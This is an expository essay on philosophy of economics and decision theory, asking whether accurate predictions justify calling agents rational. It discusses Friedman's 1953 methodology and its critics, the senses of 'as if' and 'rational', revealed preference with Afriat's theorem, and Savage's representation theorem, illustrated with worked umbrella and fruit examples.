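# Whether predictive success can justify treating agents as if they were rational

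## What it means to say that an agent behaves as if it were rational

A rational-agent model describes an agent as having probabilities and utilities and as choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Economists build such models of shoppers, firms and voters, biologists build them of foraging animals, and AI researchers build them of computer programs. Few of these modellers think that a shopper or a starling actually calculates expected utilities. They usually defend the models by saying that the agent behaves as if it did, and that the predictions are accurate. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this defence in 1953, when he argued that economists should judge a model by its predictions. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether good predictions support further conclusions, such as that the agent really is rational or has good grounds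 for its beliefs. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the expressions "as if", "rational" and "predicts well".

### The rational-agent model

The expected utility of an option is a weighted average. Take the utility of each outcome the option might have, multiply it by the probability of that outcome given the option, and add up the results:

$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 for her, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10.

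| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

So she takes the umbrella. The same utilities also yield a prediction for any other morning. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 10(1 − p), which drops below 5 once p passes 0.5. The model therefore predicts that she will take the umbrella whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not.

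Her choice depends on the size of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for dry with the umbrella, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with free hands. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists today read utility as a measure of what the agent prefers rather than of pleasure, and many read probability as the agent's degree of confidence. On that reading, the probability doesn't have to reflect evidence, so the formula gives the same answer whether the walker took her 0.6 from the weather service or from a horoscope.

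People use the theory to say how agents should choose, to describe how they do choose, or only to predict their choices, with no claim about the psychology behind them. In many real situations people's choices go against its predictions, but that does not settle whether they ought to choose as it recommends.

### Behaving like B and being B

A philosopher of economics who also builds models of voting has sorted out what modellers mean by "as if". Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*, starts from a schema that he credits to the philosopher Uskali Mäki:

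*A behaves as if it were B.*

The claim that A behaves as if it were B is true if A does, in the respects that matter, what B would do. Lehtinen separates this claim about behaviour from what he calls the underlying attribution, "A is B", which the speaker does not assert. An economist who thought that shoppers really computed expected utilities would say that they do, without "as if".

Lehtinen calls an assumption *accurate* if it describes the behaviour correctly and *realistic* if it identifies the right causes. An as-if claim can be accurate, but it never explains by itself why A acts as B would. That requires a separate explanation with its own evidence.

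Mäki suggested that "as if" might also express uncertainty about whether A is B. Lehtinen disagrees, and I think he uses a good test, which is to ask what the speaker would do on learning that A is not B. If people turned out not to be rational, a speaker who had merely been unsure would withdraw the claim, but one who was describing behaviour could let it stand.

He then finds three uses of the phrase. Modellers often use it to mark an inaccuracy that they consider negligible. Air resistance hardly slows a stone dropped from a roof, so the stone, unlike a feather, falls as if it were in a vacuum. The attribution of a vacuum matters here, because the claim becomes more accurate as the air gets thinner. In a looser variant, the modeller concedes that even the claim about behaviour is false. An economist might say that people do not optimise, but that the model needs some link between individuals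 and the market, and the market result does not depend on the details.

People also use "as if" to ascribe mental states that everyone knows to be absent. Friedman's example was the expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew the formulas of mechanics. Lehtinen uses a model of strategic voting, in which people sometimes vote for a candidate other than their favourite. Each voter in the model receives a noisy numerical signal about how many others prefer one alternative to another, turns it into a probability by a formula whose derivation fills four pages, and multiplies that probability by utilities. No real voter does this, but Lehtinen holds that the model still describes voters well because they do reason, without arithmetic, about roughly how likely each candidate is to win and how much they care. For example, a voter who prefers Right to Centre and Centre to Left, and who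 thinks Right has the least chance, is more likely to switch to Centre if she abhors Left than if she barely minds it. Lehtinen asserts that voters think this way but does not test it, so the example shows what would make such a claim true but is not evidence for it.

Modellers also say "as if" to avoid committing themselves to any assumption about an agent's mind. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted to keep the room at a steady temperature, and this is true because engineers built it to do that, whether or not thermostats can have desires. The game theorist Ken Binmore similarly describes an imaginary chooser, Eve, who chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. For Binmore, utility is a number that summarises Eve's choices, so she cannot aim at it, and it is a mistake to say that she picked one option *because* its utility was higher. The claim about Eve is true exactly when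 her preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, regardless of what she thinks. As Lehtinen points out, Eve might even deliberate in terms of expected utility and still violate the conditions by making errors in her sums.

So two modellers can both write that people "act as if they maximised expected utility" and need different evidence for it. If voters voted from habit and never weighed the candidates' chances, Lehtinen's claim would be false, but Binmore's would still hold as long as their choices were consistent. Correctly predicted choices therefore bear directly on Binmore's claim but are at best indirect evidence for Lehtinen's, because habit might have produced the same votes.

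Hans Vaihinger, a German Kant scholar, made the phrase "as if" prominent in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger*, he had worked out the core of his theory by 1877 but published *The Philosophy of As-If* only in 1911. For Vaihinger, a useful fiction is an assumption that people know to be false but keep because it serves some purpose. *Vaihinger's Fictionalism Meets Binmore's Knowledge-as-Commitment* (Weymark, 2021) discusses one of his examples, Adam Smith's treatment of people as pure egoists to understand markets. Vaihinger contrasted fictions with hypotheses, which further experience could show to be true.

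### Instrumentalism and realism

Instrumentalism is the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and its assumptions need not be true. Fine (1998), in *Fictionalism*, describes it as the view that what matters about a theory is its reliability in practice. Scientific realists hold that a theory's success can be good reason to believe it is at least approximately true, including what it implies about things nobody can observe. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, argues that economists are having a local version of this dispute when they disagree about whether preferences are states of mind or only a way of describing choices.

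In *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, Tiefensee (2015) explains that realists and instrumentalists disagree about the everyday assumption behind the mathematics of rational choice, that a rational agent chooses the best means to its ends given its beliefs. They are not debating whether people calculate with utility functions. Realists take the assumption as an empirical claim about what causes people's decisions. They think tests must show whether people are like that, and they expect the answer to be roughly yes. Instrumentalists use the assumption to generate predictions. They agree that whether real people choose this way is an open question, and they either answer no or decline to answer.

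Tiefensee rejects both positions. She argues that to call a choice rational is to evaluate it against a standard. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, she adds that nobody can interpret a person without assuming some rationality. For example, we infer that a man wants water and believes the glass contains it because this desire and belief together make sense of his drinking. If nothing he did made sense in this way, we would have no grounds for attributing beliefs or desires to him. On this view, an agent can have lapses in rationality but cannot be irrational throughout.

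If Tiefensee is right, no run of successful predictions could confirm that people are rational in this minimal sense, because anyone who describes them as agents has already assumed it. Her argument does not settle which beliefs and desires an agent has, as she accepts. It also does not settle whether a thermostat is an agent in the first place, and disputes about animals and machines are often about whether they are agents.

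### Three senses of "rational"

The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik, in *Meanings of Rationality* (2006), distinguished three uses of the word "rational". Philosophers and psychologists call a belief or action rational if it came from appropriate reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent, so that some utility function could have produced them, regardless of how the agent arrived at them. Biologists call behaviour rational if it serves the animal's fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes.

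The biologists' standard can conflict with the economists'. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a commentary on work by Kacelnik and two colleagues, describes animals that sometimes try options that yield less food, apparently to check whether their surroundings have changed. Their choices look intransitive, as if they preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but the behaviour is adaptive. Fitness is therefore distinct from the rationality of an agent's choices or beliefs.

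The philosophers' sense covers both actions and beliefs, and a person can have good reasons for one without having them for the other. There are therefore three senses of "rational" to distinguish: consistent choice, reasoned choice and justified belief, meaning a belief held on an adequate basis. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, so a walker knows that it will rain if she believes it will, her belief is true, and it is justified. Philosophers disagree about whether the believer must have access to the basis of her belief.

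Three neighbours with umbrellas show how an agent can have one of the three without the others.

- Ruth takes her umbrella whenever the man across the road carries his. He reads the forecast and carries it whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. Ruth copies him out of habit and has no opinion about the weather. Her choices fit the model with utilities of 5, 0 and 10 perfectly, but she weighs nothing and has no belief about rain to justify.
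- Omar weighs the options every morning, but he gets his chance of rain from a horoscope and is bad at multiplication. He takes the umbrella at 60% and leaves it at home at 70%. If he likes walking dry with free hands better than getting wet, no fixed utilities for the three outcomes can produce that pattern, since more rain only makes leaving the umbrella worse. His choices are reasoned, badly, and they are not consistent.
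- Petra has read the forecast and has a well-founded belief about the chance of rain. She then rushes out with whatever her hand lands on. The belief is justified, and it plays no part in what she carries.

### Three kinds of predictive success

Suppose an economist who knows nothing about the man across the road records the forecast and Ruth's choice on thirty October mornings, then picks utilities that fit all thirty choices. This is success on the data used to build the model. With a single morning it would be worthless, because some utilities would fit whatever Ruth did. At a 60% chance of rain, for example, utilities of 5, 0 and 10 fit taking an umbrella, while utilities of 4, 2 and 8 fit leaving it behind. A longer record is harder to fit, and no utilities fit both of Omar's two mornings.

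In November the economist keeps the utilities fixed and predicts thirty more mornings correctly. This success on new data from the same conditions rules out the worry that the economist merely tailored them to October, but Ruth is still copying her neighbour.

Then the man across the road moves away. The model still predicts that Ruth will take an umbrella every morning the forecast is above 50%, but she walks out into the rain without one. If she had been weighing the forecast, she would have kept taking one. The third kind of success is success after conditions change, and the model's failure here shows that Ruth was copying the man. It matters which condition changes, because the model would have kept predicting Ruth correctly if the man had stayed and the winter had turned wetter.

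A model can predict well on the data used to build it, on new data from the same conditions, or after conditions change. Calling an agent rational can mean that its choices are consistent, that it reaches them by reasoning, or that its beliefs are justified. The question is which kinds of predictive success can support which of these claims.

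## Friedman's argument that a model should be judged by its predictions

The best-known defence of as-if models, Friedman's (1953) *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, began as a reply to research on how firms make decisions. In the 1930s and 1940s, several economists asked business managers how they set prices, or studied how individual firms reached decisions, and concluded that managers do not make the calculations that the textbook model of the firm assumes. Friedman answered that such findings are largely irrelevant unless someone shows that a different model predicts better. Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that Friedman's essay is the only one on method that many economists, perhaps most, have read.

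### The argument in steps

Friedman spreads his argument over forty pages, and commentators still disagree about what it is. One reasonable reconstruction goes like this:

1. The aim of a positive science, which studies what is rather than what ought to be, is a theory that correctly predicts things nobody has yet observed.
2. An important theory predicts a lot from a little, so it leaves out nearly everything about its subject. Its assumptions are therefore never completely realistic.
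3. The sensible question about an assumption is whether it is a good enough approximation for the purpose in hand.
4. Nobody can answer that question by inspecting the assumption. The only way to answer it is to see whether the theory predicts accurately enough.
5. So checking the assumptions against reality is not a separate test. The only relevant test of a theory is to compare its predictions with experience, and the predictions that count are those about the class of phenomena it sets out to explain.

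Friedman uses "prediction" broadly. A claim about something that happened in 1906 counts as a prediction if it follows from a hypothesis and the person making it has not seen the records. He also compares hypotheses with one another, so a hypothesis with a few failures may still be acceptable if its rivals do worse. Of the three kinds of predictive success, he wants economics to achieve the hardest, since he says its task is to predict the consequences of any change in circumstances. But he does not require a model to have succeeded under changed circumstances before economists accept it.

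The restriction at the end of step 5 is unusual even among instrumentalists, who normally judge a theory by all its observable consequences. If the model says that managers compare the cost of one more unit with the revenue from it, what managers do in their offices is one of those consequences. Hausman (2007), in the anthology *The Philosophy of Economics*, argues that the survey results therefore bear on the theory's predictions just as market data do. Friedman can set the surveys aside only because he limits the test to the prices and quantities that the economist wanted to predict.

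### The ball, the leaves, the billiard player and the firm

A body falling in a vacuum covers a distance of s = ½gt², where g is about 32 feet per second per second. A ball dropped from a roof 64 feet up should therefore land after two seconds, and a compact ball very nearly does. The air around it exerts a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, and Friedman asks whether 15 is close enough to zero for the formula to apply. We can't judge that from the number alone, since the same pressure is also 2,160 pounds per square foot or 0.0075 tons per square inch. At that pressure the formula works for the ball but fails badly for a feather. It also does worse for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, although the air there is thinner. The formula predicts that the ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and reach 800 feet per second, but a real ball stops speeding up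 well before it reaches the ground.

Friedman uses the example to support step 4. He argues that the vacuum assumption counts as false for a feather because the formula fails there, not the other way around. How much error is too much depends on how well rival theories do and on what greater accuracy would require. The hypothesis includes a statement of the circumstances in which the formula works, and this statement is continually revised in light of experience.

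Friedman's example of the leaves on a tree involves a complete fiction rather than a small error. He supposes that each leaf places itself as if it wanted as much sunlight as possible given where its neighbours are, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, and that the difference shrinks or disappears on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the south side. Leaves don't want or know anything and can't change places, but Friedman replies that the hypothesis is only about their density. He does prefer the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow more thickly where they get more sun, but because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not because it is more realistic.

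The two hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when a potted tree is turned halfway round. If leaves could relocate at once, they would gather on the newly sunny side the same day. If they only grow more thickly in the sun, the tree would stay lopsided for some time. Measurements of undisturbed trees alone would give no reason to favour either prediction.

Friedman's expert billiard player shoots as if he knew mechanics, judged every angle exactly and did rapid calculations. Friedman doesn't think the player does any of this. He trusts predictions based on this assumption because someone who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert. If we asked the player how he does it, he might say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. The example explains why Friedman gives so little weight to what people say about their own methods.

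Friedman calls it "only a short step" from these cases to the claim that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns and knew everything they needed to do so. They expand each activity until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue it brings in. A manager may say that he prices at average cost, but Friedman finds this about as helpful as the player's answer. He argues instead that firms that strayed far from maximum returns would probably not survive, whatever process guided them. He also cites countless applications of the hypothesis that have failed to contradict it, although he admits that this record is scattered through memoranda and articles and is extremely hard to document.

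Friedman says that the immediate cause of managers' behaviour might be habit or random chance. He does not conclude that managers reason well, so economists cannot use his argument to show that firms make reasoned choices.

### Two concessions

Friedman concedes that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do, so accurate predictions are never enough to choose one. His example is a tax that raises the price of a commodity by exactly the amount of the tax. This price rise fits both a competitive industry with a stable demand curve and a horizontal supply curve, and a monopoly with constant costs and a demand curve of a particular shape.

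He doesn't give the shape, but it is easy to find one that works. Suppose buyers want $q = Ae^{-p}$ units at price p. In a competitive industry where each unit costs 3 to make, the price is 3, and a tax of t per unit raises it to 3 + t. A monopolist whose units cost only 2 chooses p to maximise

$(p - 2 - t)\,Ae^{-p}$

and the best price is again 3 + t. So the two industries charge the same price and sell the same quantity whatever the tax. An economist with a complete record of taxes, prices and sales could not tell them apart, although a look at the accounts would settle the matter.

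Friedman accepts that the choice between equally successful hypotheses is to some extent arbitrary. He suggests preferring simple ones, which need less information to yield a prediction, and fruitful ones, which predict more precisely and over a wider area. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki points out that realists often treat such virtues as a guide to truth, while an instrumentalist can deny that they are.

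Friedman's other concession is in a footnote to his claim that, in general, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He adds there that the converse does not hold, so unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory. Mäki thinks the main claim is still too strong. A model that assumed infinite air pressure, or managers who tried to maximise their losses, would be less realistic than the usual ones and no better.

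Friedman also concludes more than his reason for the claim supports. He says that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Mäki answers that leaving something out is different from saying something false. A theory can omit nearly everything about wheat traders and still be right about what they want.

### The cigarette industry

Friedman considers how a permanent increase in the US federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices. He expects that an economist would get broadly correct results by treating the manufacturers as if they made an identical product and were in perfect competition, where no single firm can influence the price. He gives no data to support this forecast.

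The same assumption would have misled an economist about price control in the Second World War. The manufacturers' costs must have risen, and perfect competitors facing higher costs would have produced less at the old price. Smokers meanwhile had more money and presumably wanted more cigarettes at that price. The competitive model therefore implies both a shortage and a fall in production. In fact, firms kept reasonably well to the legal maximum price and produced substantially more. Friedman attributes this to each firm's desire to keep its market share and the standing of its brand, and to the excess-profits tax, which shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government.

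The two invented industries from the tax example show how a perfect predictive record can hide such a difference. If the price is frozen at 3 and the cost of a unit rises by 0.5, the competitive producers lose 0.5 on every unit and stop producing. The monopolist still earns 0.5 per unit and keeps supplying everyone who wants to buy at 3, including new customers. The cigarette industry was not a monopoly, but an economist who knew only its response to taxes would also have been unable to predict its response to a price freeze.

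How, other than from past predictions, could the economist have known that the competitive model was safe for the tax but unsafe for price control? Friedman says that economists would "doubtless" have recognised the problem before the event. He argues more generally that no set of rules for applying a model can cover every case. A chalk mark, for example, is a line to someone drawing a demand curve, a surface to someone colouring a map and a solid to a manufacturer of chalk. Scientists therefore need judgement, which they acquire through experience in the right scientific surroundings.

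That may well describe how economists choose models, but it doesn't explain what they base their judgement on. In the cigarette case the answer seems fairly clear. An economist could have noticed that smokers ask for cigarettes by brand, which bears on whether firms sell an identical product, as the model assumes. This matters for price control because a firm that stops supplying its customers may not get them back. It matters much less for a tax that falls on every brand alike.

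Friedman makes some room for this kind of evidence later in the essay. He considers the hypothesis that firms seek profit by any means, including monopoly. The hypothesis predicts that sellers in certain industries will use basing-point pricing, all quoting delivered prices as if the goods came from the same agreed place. He thinks success in predicting the prices should make us somewhat more confident that the sellers' letters and memoranda will show a conspiracy that would stand up in court, though it does not guarantee this. How much more confident depends on how closely related we judge the two kinds of phenomena to be. By that standard, a tax and a price ceiling look closely related, because both are government measures that act on the price of cigarettes. An economist has to know something about how each measure affects the firms to see that the model will handle only one of them.

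### The F-twist

The economist Paul Samuelson coined the name "F-twist" for Friedman's view that false assumptions do not count against a theory with successful predictions. He and the philosopher Ernest Nagel criticised it at a meeting of the American Economic Association in 1962. So did Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, in a short comment that came out in 1963 and that Hausman reprints. Simon breaks the theory of the firm into three statements:

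- X: Business managers want to maximise profits.
- Y: They can and do make the calculations that identify the most profitable course.
- Z: Prices and quantities are at the levels that maximise the firms' profits.

As Simon reads him, Friedman holds that it doesn't matter if businessmen neither want to maximize profits (X) nor make the calculations needed to do so (Y), as long as prices and quantities are at the levels that maximize firms' profits (Z). Simon credits Nagel and Samuelson with exposing the fallacy in this. The truth of Z does not support X and Y, or those consequences of them that don't follow from Z alone. Simon adds that nobody has observed Z to be true, because an outside investigator is no better than the firm at working out which output would be the most profitable. If Z is valid, he argues, it must be because it follows from true statements about managers, and the evidence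 is heavily against Y. He wants economists to find out what managers really do and build a new theory of markets on that.

Simon also disputes the comparison with physics. Galileo could reason about perfect vacuums because real conditions sometimes come close enough to them that results for the ideal case are approximately right. The formula neglects drag, which increases with speed. A ball dropped from 30,000 feet speeds up until drag is as strong as gravity, so its fall is much further from the ideal case than the drop from the roof, and the formula does worse even though the air is thinner at that height. Physicists can work this out from a more general theory without first watching the formula fail, which counts against step 4.

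The economist Lawrence Boland defended Friedman in *A Critique of Friedman's Critics* (1979). It is a fallacy to infer that assumptions are true because their predictions are, but Boland held that Friedman never does so. He read Friedman as an instrumentalist, which would mean that critics who demand true assumptions do not address Friedman's position. Not all the critics accepted this, and Hoyningen-Huene (2022), in *Revisiting F53*, cites a 1980 response by Bruce Caldwell.

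Boland's reply to the charge of fallacy seems right. Navigators used Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy for centuries after astronomers had refuted it, and as Hausman notes, a realist can use it too. The logical objection therefore applies only when prediction is used as a test of truth. It does mean that accurate price forecasts can't prove that managers calculate how to maximize profits. Friedman could also answer Simon's complaint about Z by saying that economists test Z's consequences, such as the effect of a tax, without needing to know any firm's best output.

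Boland's reply doesn't answer one part of Simon's case. Economists want statements about managers partly to derive conclusions about taxes and other policies, including some they can't test directly. If the statements are false, some of those conclusions may be false too, even if every prediction so far has been correct. This is a problem for anyone who uses the model, including an instrumentalist.

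### What an unrealistic assumption claims

The philosopher Alan Musgrave argued in 1981 that economists use the word "assumption" for three different claims. The cigarette model can illustrate all three.

| Kind of assumption | What the modeller claims | "Cigarette firms make an identical product" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligibility | A factor makes too little difference to matter | Brands hardly affect how far a tax raises the price |
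| Domain | The theory applies only where the factor is absent | The model covers only industries in which buyers do not care about brands |
| Heuristic | Ignoring the factor is a first step, and a later version will include it | The next version will add brand loyalty |

If the sentence is a negligibility assumption, it may well be true of the tax, but it is false of wartime price control. If it is a domain assumption, the model does not apply to cigarettes. If it is a heuristic assumption, the modeller should not expect accurate predictions until the later version is ready. A false assumption is therefore harmless only in some of its uses. Friedman's slogan about significance gets domain assumptions backwards, since a theory is less significant if it applies only in rare conditions. The classification also shows how a modeller can protect a theory after a failed prediction, by recasting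 a negligibility assumption as a domain assumption.

Mäki uses this objection to defend Friedman in part. He agrees that claims about negligibility, and about where a model applies, must be true, and he finds both kinds of claim implicit in Friedman's essay. When Friedman says that a ball falls as if in a vacuum, he can mean that air resistance makes a negligible difference to this ball, which is true. Scientists check such claims by testing predictions. On this account, prediction is still a test of usefulness, and Musgrave's objection rules out only the idea that truth is irrelevant.

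On the realist rereading, the vacuum is a fiction but gravity is real. Mäki says that physicists use the fiction to study gravity separately from air pressure, magnetism and the pull of the Moon. The matching fiction about firms is that they have no motive except profit. Mäki thinks Friedman is mistaken to compare the vacuum with profit maximisation itself, because assuming a vacuum means assuming that a force is absent, while assuming profit maximisation means assuming that a motive is present. The profit motive therefore corresponds to gravity, and a realist needs it to exist. The cigarette case fits this reading well. The competitive model assumed that firms had no desire for market share, which did no harm to its predictions about the tax but a great deal of harm to its predictions about price control.

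Mäki makes no claim about what Friedman intended and admits that he is partly rewriting the essay. He has to set aside Friedman's example of the leaves, because leaves have no desire for sunlight that a model could isolate. According to Hoyningen-Huene, Mariyani-Squire strongly objected to Mäki's rereading in a 2017 paper and defended the essay's instrumentalist stance. An economist who adopts Mäki's position must also show that the profit motive is at work in the firms she studies, and she can't do that with correct price forecasts alone.

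### Looking under the hood

Hausman's objection is the most damaging for an instrumentalist, because it grants that prediction is all that matters. "Why Look Under the Hood?" (1992), as Picchio summarises it, compares assessing a model to buying a used car. The buyer wants a car that will run safely, economically and comfortably, and can assess this by inspecting the parts under the hood as well as by taking a road test. A cracked hose may not affect a ten-minute drive but may still make the car break down later. The inspection would add nothing if the buyer could test the car on every journey it would ever make. Economists can never test a model that completely, because they want to use it in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

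Picchio describes this as a gap between two premises. Friedman infers from the aim of correctly predicting certain phenomena that only data about those phenomena are relevant to a theory. But other data may help show whether the predictions will remain correct. Hausman later called this diagnosis, or using knowledge of causes to work out why a model might fail in new conditions.

Picchio's main evidence is that Friedman did this himself. In the 1960s many economists relied on the Phillips curve, an inverse relation between inflation and unemployment that had fit the data well. It seemed to imply that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation. Friedman denied this in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968, with an argument about what workers believe. When prices begin to rise unexpectedly, workers judge wage offers by the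 old prices, so they accept jobs at wages that will buy less than they think. Once they notice, they demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to its former level while inflation stays high. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the recession of 1973–1975, as his argument had implied.

Friedman criticised the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, for making an unrealistic assumption about workers. The curve's predictions had been good, so a defender could have quoted Friedman's own 1953 essay against him. Friedman could have answered that he was proposing a rival hypothesis and would let later data decide between the two. Picchio allows for this reply but points out that governments needed advice before the data came in. Picchio also acknowledges that historians dispute parts of this account of the 1960s, but his argument depends only on the reasoning in Friedman's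 address. Robert Lucas later extended Friedman's criticism to economic models in general in the Lucas critique.

The philosopher Julian Reiss gives the fullest recent reply on the instrumentalist side in *Idealization and the Aims of Economics: Three Cheers for Instrumentalism* (2012). He argues that once a model is useful for its purpose, its truth adds nothing. He also doubts that searching for causal structure helps economists as much as realists suppose, and thinks they do better to pursue achievable aims than truths that may be out of reach. If he is right, examining how a model works will often be of little help, because economists will not understand what they find or will not be able to rely on it in new conditions.

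How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies across economics. Reiss replies by defending usefulness as the aim, but Hausman's argument does not depend on any other aim. An economist who cares only about forecasts still has a reason to use surveys of managers when they improve the forecasts. Picchio makes the same case for psychological and neurophysiological data, which he thinks may be essential for diagnosing when a model will fail.

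## How beliefs and utilities are inferred from choices

A rational-agent model needs utilities and probabilities before it can predict anything. Nobody can observe these directly, so modellers usually infer them from choices the agent has already made, as the economist did with Ruth's thirty October mornings. Economists, decision theorists and computer scientists have each developed methods for this, and all three fields have found that many different combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the same choices.

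### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could study what people buy without asking what goes on in their heads. If a buyer takes one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she likes it at least as much. The method works like this:

1. Record the prices and the bundle she bought on each occasion.
2. Work out what other bundles would have cost at those prices. If she bought x when y cost no more, x is "directly revealed preferred" to y. If y cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have had y and a little more of everything.
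3. Join these comparisons into chains. If her purchases put x above y and y above z, then x is "revealed preferred" to z.
4. Look for contradictions.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, defines a contradiction. It requires that if a chain leads from x to y, then y is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to x. Write $x^t$ for the bundle she bought at prices $p^t$. Then whenever $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $x^s$,

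$p^s \cdot x^s \le p^s \cdot x^t$

Suppose a woman buys apples and pears on two occasions, and (3, 1) means three apples and one pear.

| Prices (apple, pear) | Cost of (3, 1) | Cost of (1, 3) | She buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 5 | (3, 1) |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 7 | (1, 3) |

On the first occasion she bought (3, 1) although (1, 3) was cheaper, so she strictly prefers (3, 1). On the second she bought (1, 3) although (3, 1) was cheaper, so she strictly prefers (1, 3). No fixed utility function on which more fruit is better is consistent with both purchases. Economists often measure the size of such a violation by shrinking all the buyer's budgets by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. Here each budget has to shrink from 7 to 5, so she scores 5/7, or about 0.71, on Afriat's efficiency index, compared with 1 for a consistent buyer.

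The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only thing an observer needs to check. According to Afriat's theorem, a finite record of purchases at positive prices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, on which more is better, makes every purchase at least as good as anything else the buyer could have afforded. That function can always be continuous and concave. To build it, find a number $U_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

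$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$

and then give each bundle x the smallest of the values $U_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$.

Suppose the woman had bought the bundles the other way round, (1, 3) at prices (2, 1) and (3, 1) at prices (1, 2). Each would have cost her 5, and the bundle she passed over would have cost 7, so there is no contradiction. Setting both U's to 0 and both λ's to 1 gives the utility function

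$u(a, b) = \min(2a + b,\; a + 2b) - 5$

for a apples and b pears. Her purchases also fit the function $a^{0.37} + b^{0.37}$, to within rounding. Now let an apple cost 3 and a pear 1, and give her 9 to spend. If her utility is the minimum function, she will buy nine pears and no apples. If it is the sum of powers, she will buy about one apple and six pears. Both functions fit the record perfectly, and an economist who had only the record could not tell which prediction to make. Purchases at more prices would narrow the range.

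Passing the test may also mean little. A buyer with 7 to spend at each of the two sets of prices in the table could spend it all by picking a random point on each budget line. She would violate GARP only if both points fell in the third of the line that she could also have afforded at the other prices, which happens one time in nine. If only her income changes and prices stay the same, she cannot violate GARP as long as she spends all her income. Economists therefore compare real buyers with simulated random ones, as Stephen Bronars did in 1987. A shopper who merely copies a consistent neighbour, as Ruth did with umbrellas, also passes.

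### Savage's theorem

To infer beliefs as well as utilities, an observer needs choices whose results depend on something the agent doesn't know. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known result about such choices, a representation theorem, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A representation theorem shows that we can describe choices obeying certain axioms as maximising some utility or expected utility.

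Savage starts with a set of states, such as rain and sun, and a set of outcomes. An act assigns an outcome to every state. The theorem takes in the agent's preferences between all possible acts, which must satisfy axioms including these:

- She can rank all the acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state makes no difference to which act she prefers.
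- If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it in every state that she thinks possible.
- If she would rather bet on rain than on heads for one prize, she would also rather do so for any other prize worth having.

A more technical axiom lets her divide the states as finely as she likes, for example by adding coin tosses. The theorem then gives out a probability P and a utility U such that she prefers act f to act g exactly when

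$\sum_s P(s)\,U(f(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,U(g(s))$

A walker's probabilities and utilities can be inferred from her choices about bets and umbrellas. She chooses between a bet that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If she switches from the rain bet to the urn bet when the urn holds more than 60 red balls, her probability of rain is 0.6. Her utilities are measured on a scale where getting wet is 0 and staying dry without carrying an umbrella is 10. If she is indifferent between staying dry with an umbrella and a gamble with a 50% chance of each of the other two outcomes, staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5.

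According to Savage's theorem, only one probability function fits an agent's preferences, and only one utility function does, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But this uniqueness assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The axioms guarantee only that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state, so the gaps in utility between outcomes could still be wider in one state than in another.

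Suppose a woman chooses between bets on the weather. One observer thinks she considers rain and sun equally likely and values each prize the same in either weather. Another thinks she gives rain a probability of 0.8, and that her utility for each prize is 0.625 times the first observer's figure if it rains and 2.5 times that figure if it is sunny.

| | 50% reading | 80% reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
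| Prize of 10 if it rains | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 |
| Prize of 10 if it is sunny | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
| Prize of 4 either way | 4 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 |

Suppose a woman is equally willing to bet on rain and on sun. She might think them equally likely, or she might think rain four times as likely but care four times as much about money on sunny days, when she can spend it at the beach. The second reading changes the probabilities of rain and sun from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, and multiplies her utilities by 0.625 in rain and 2.5 in sun. Every act has the same expected utility on both readings, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5. An observer can reinterpret her choices using any nonzero probabilities, by multiplying the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one.

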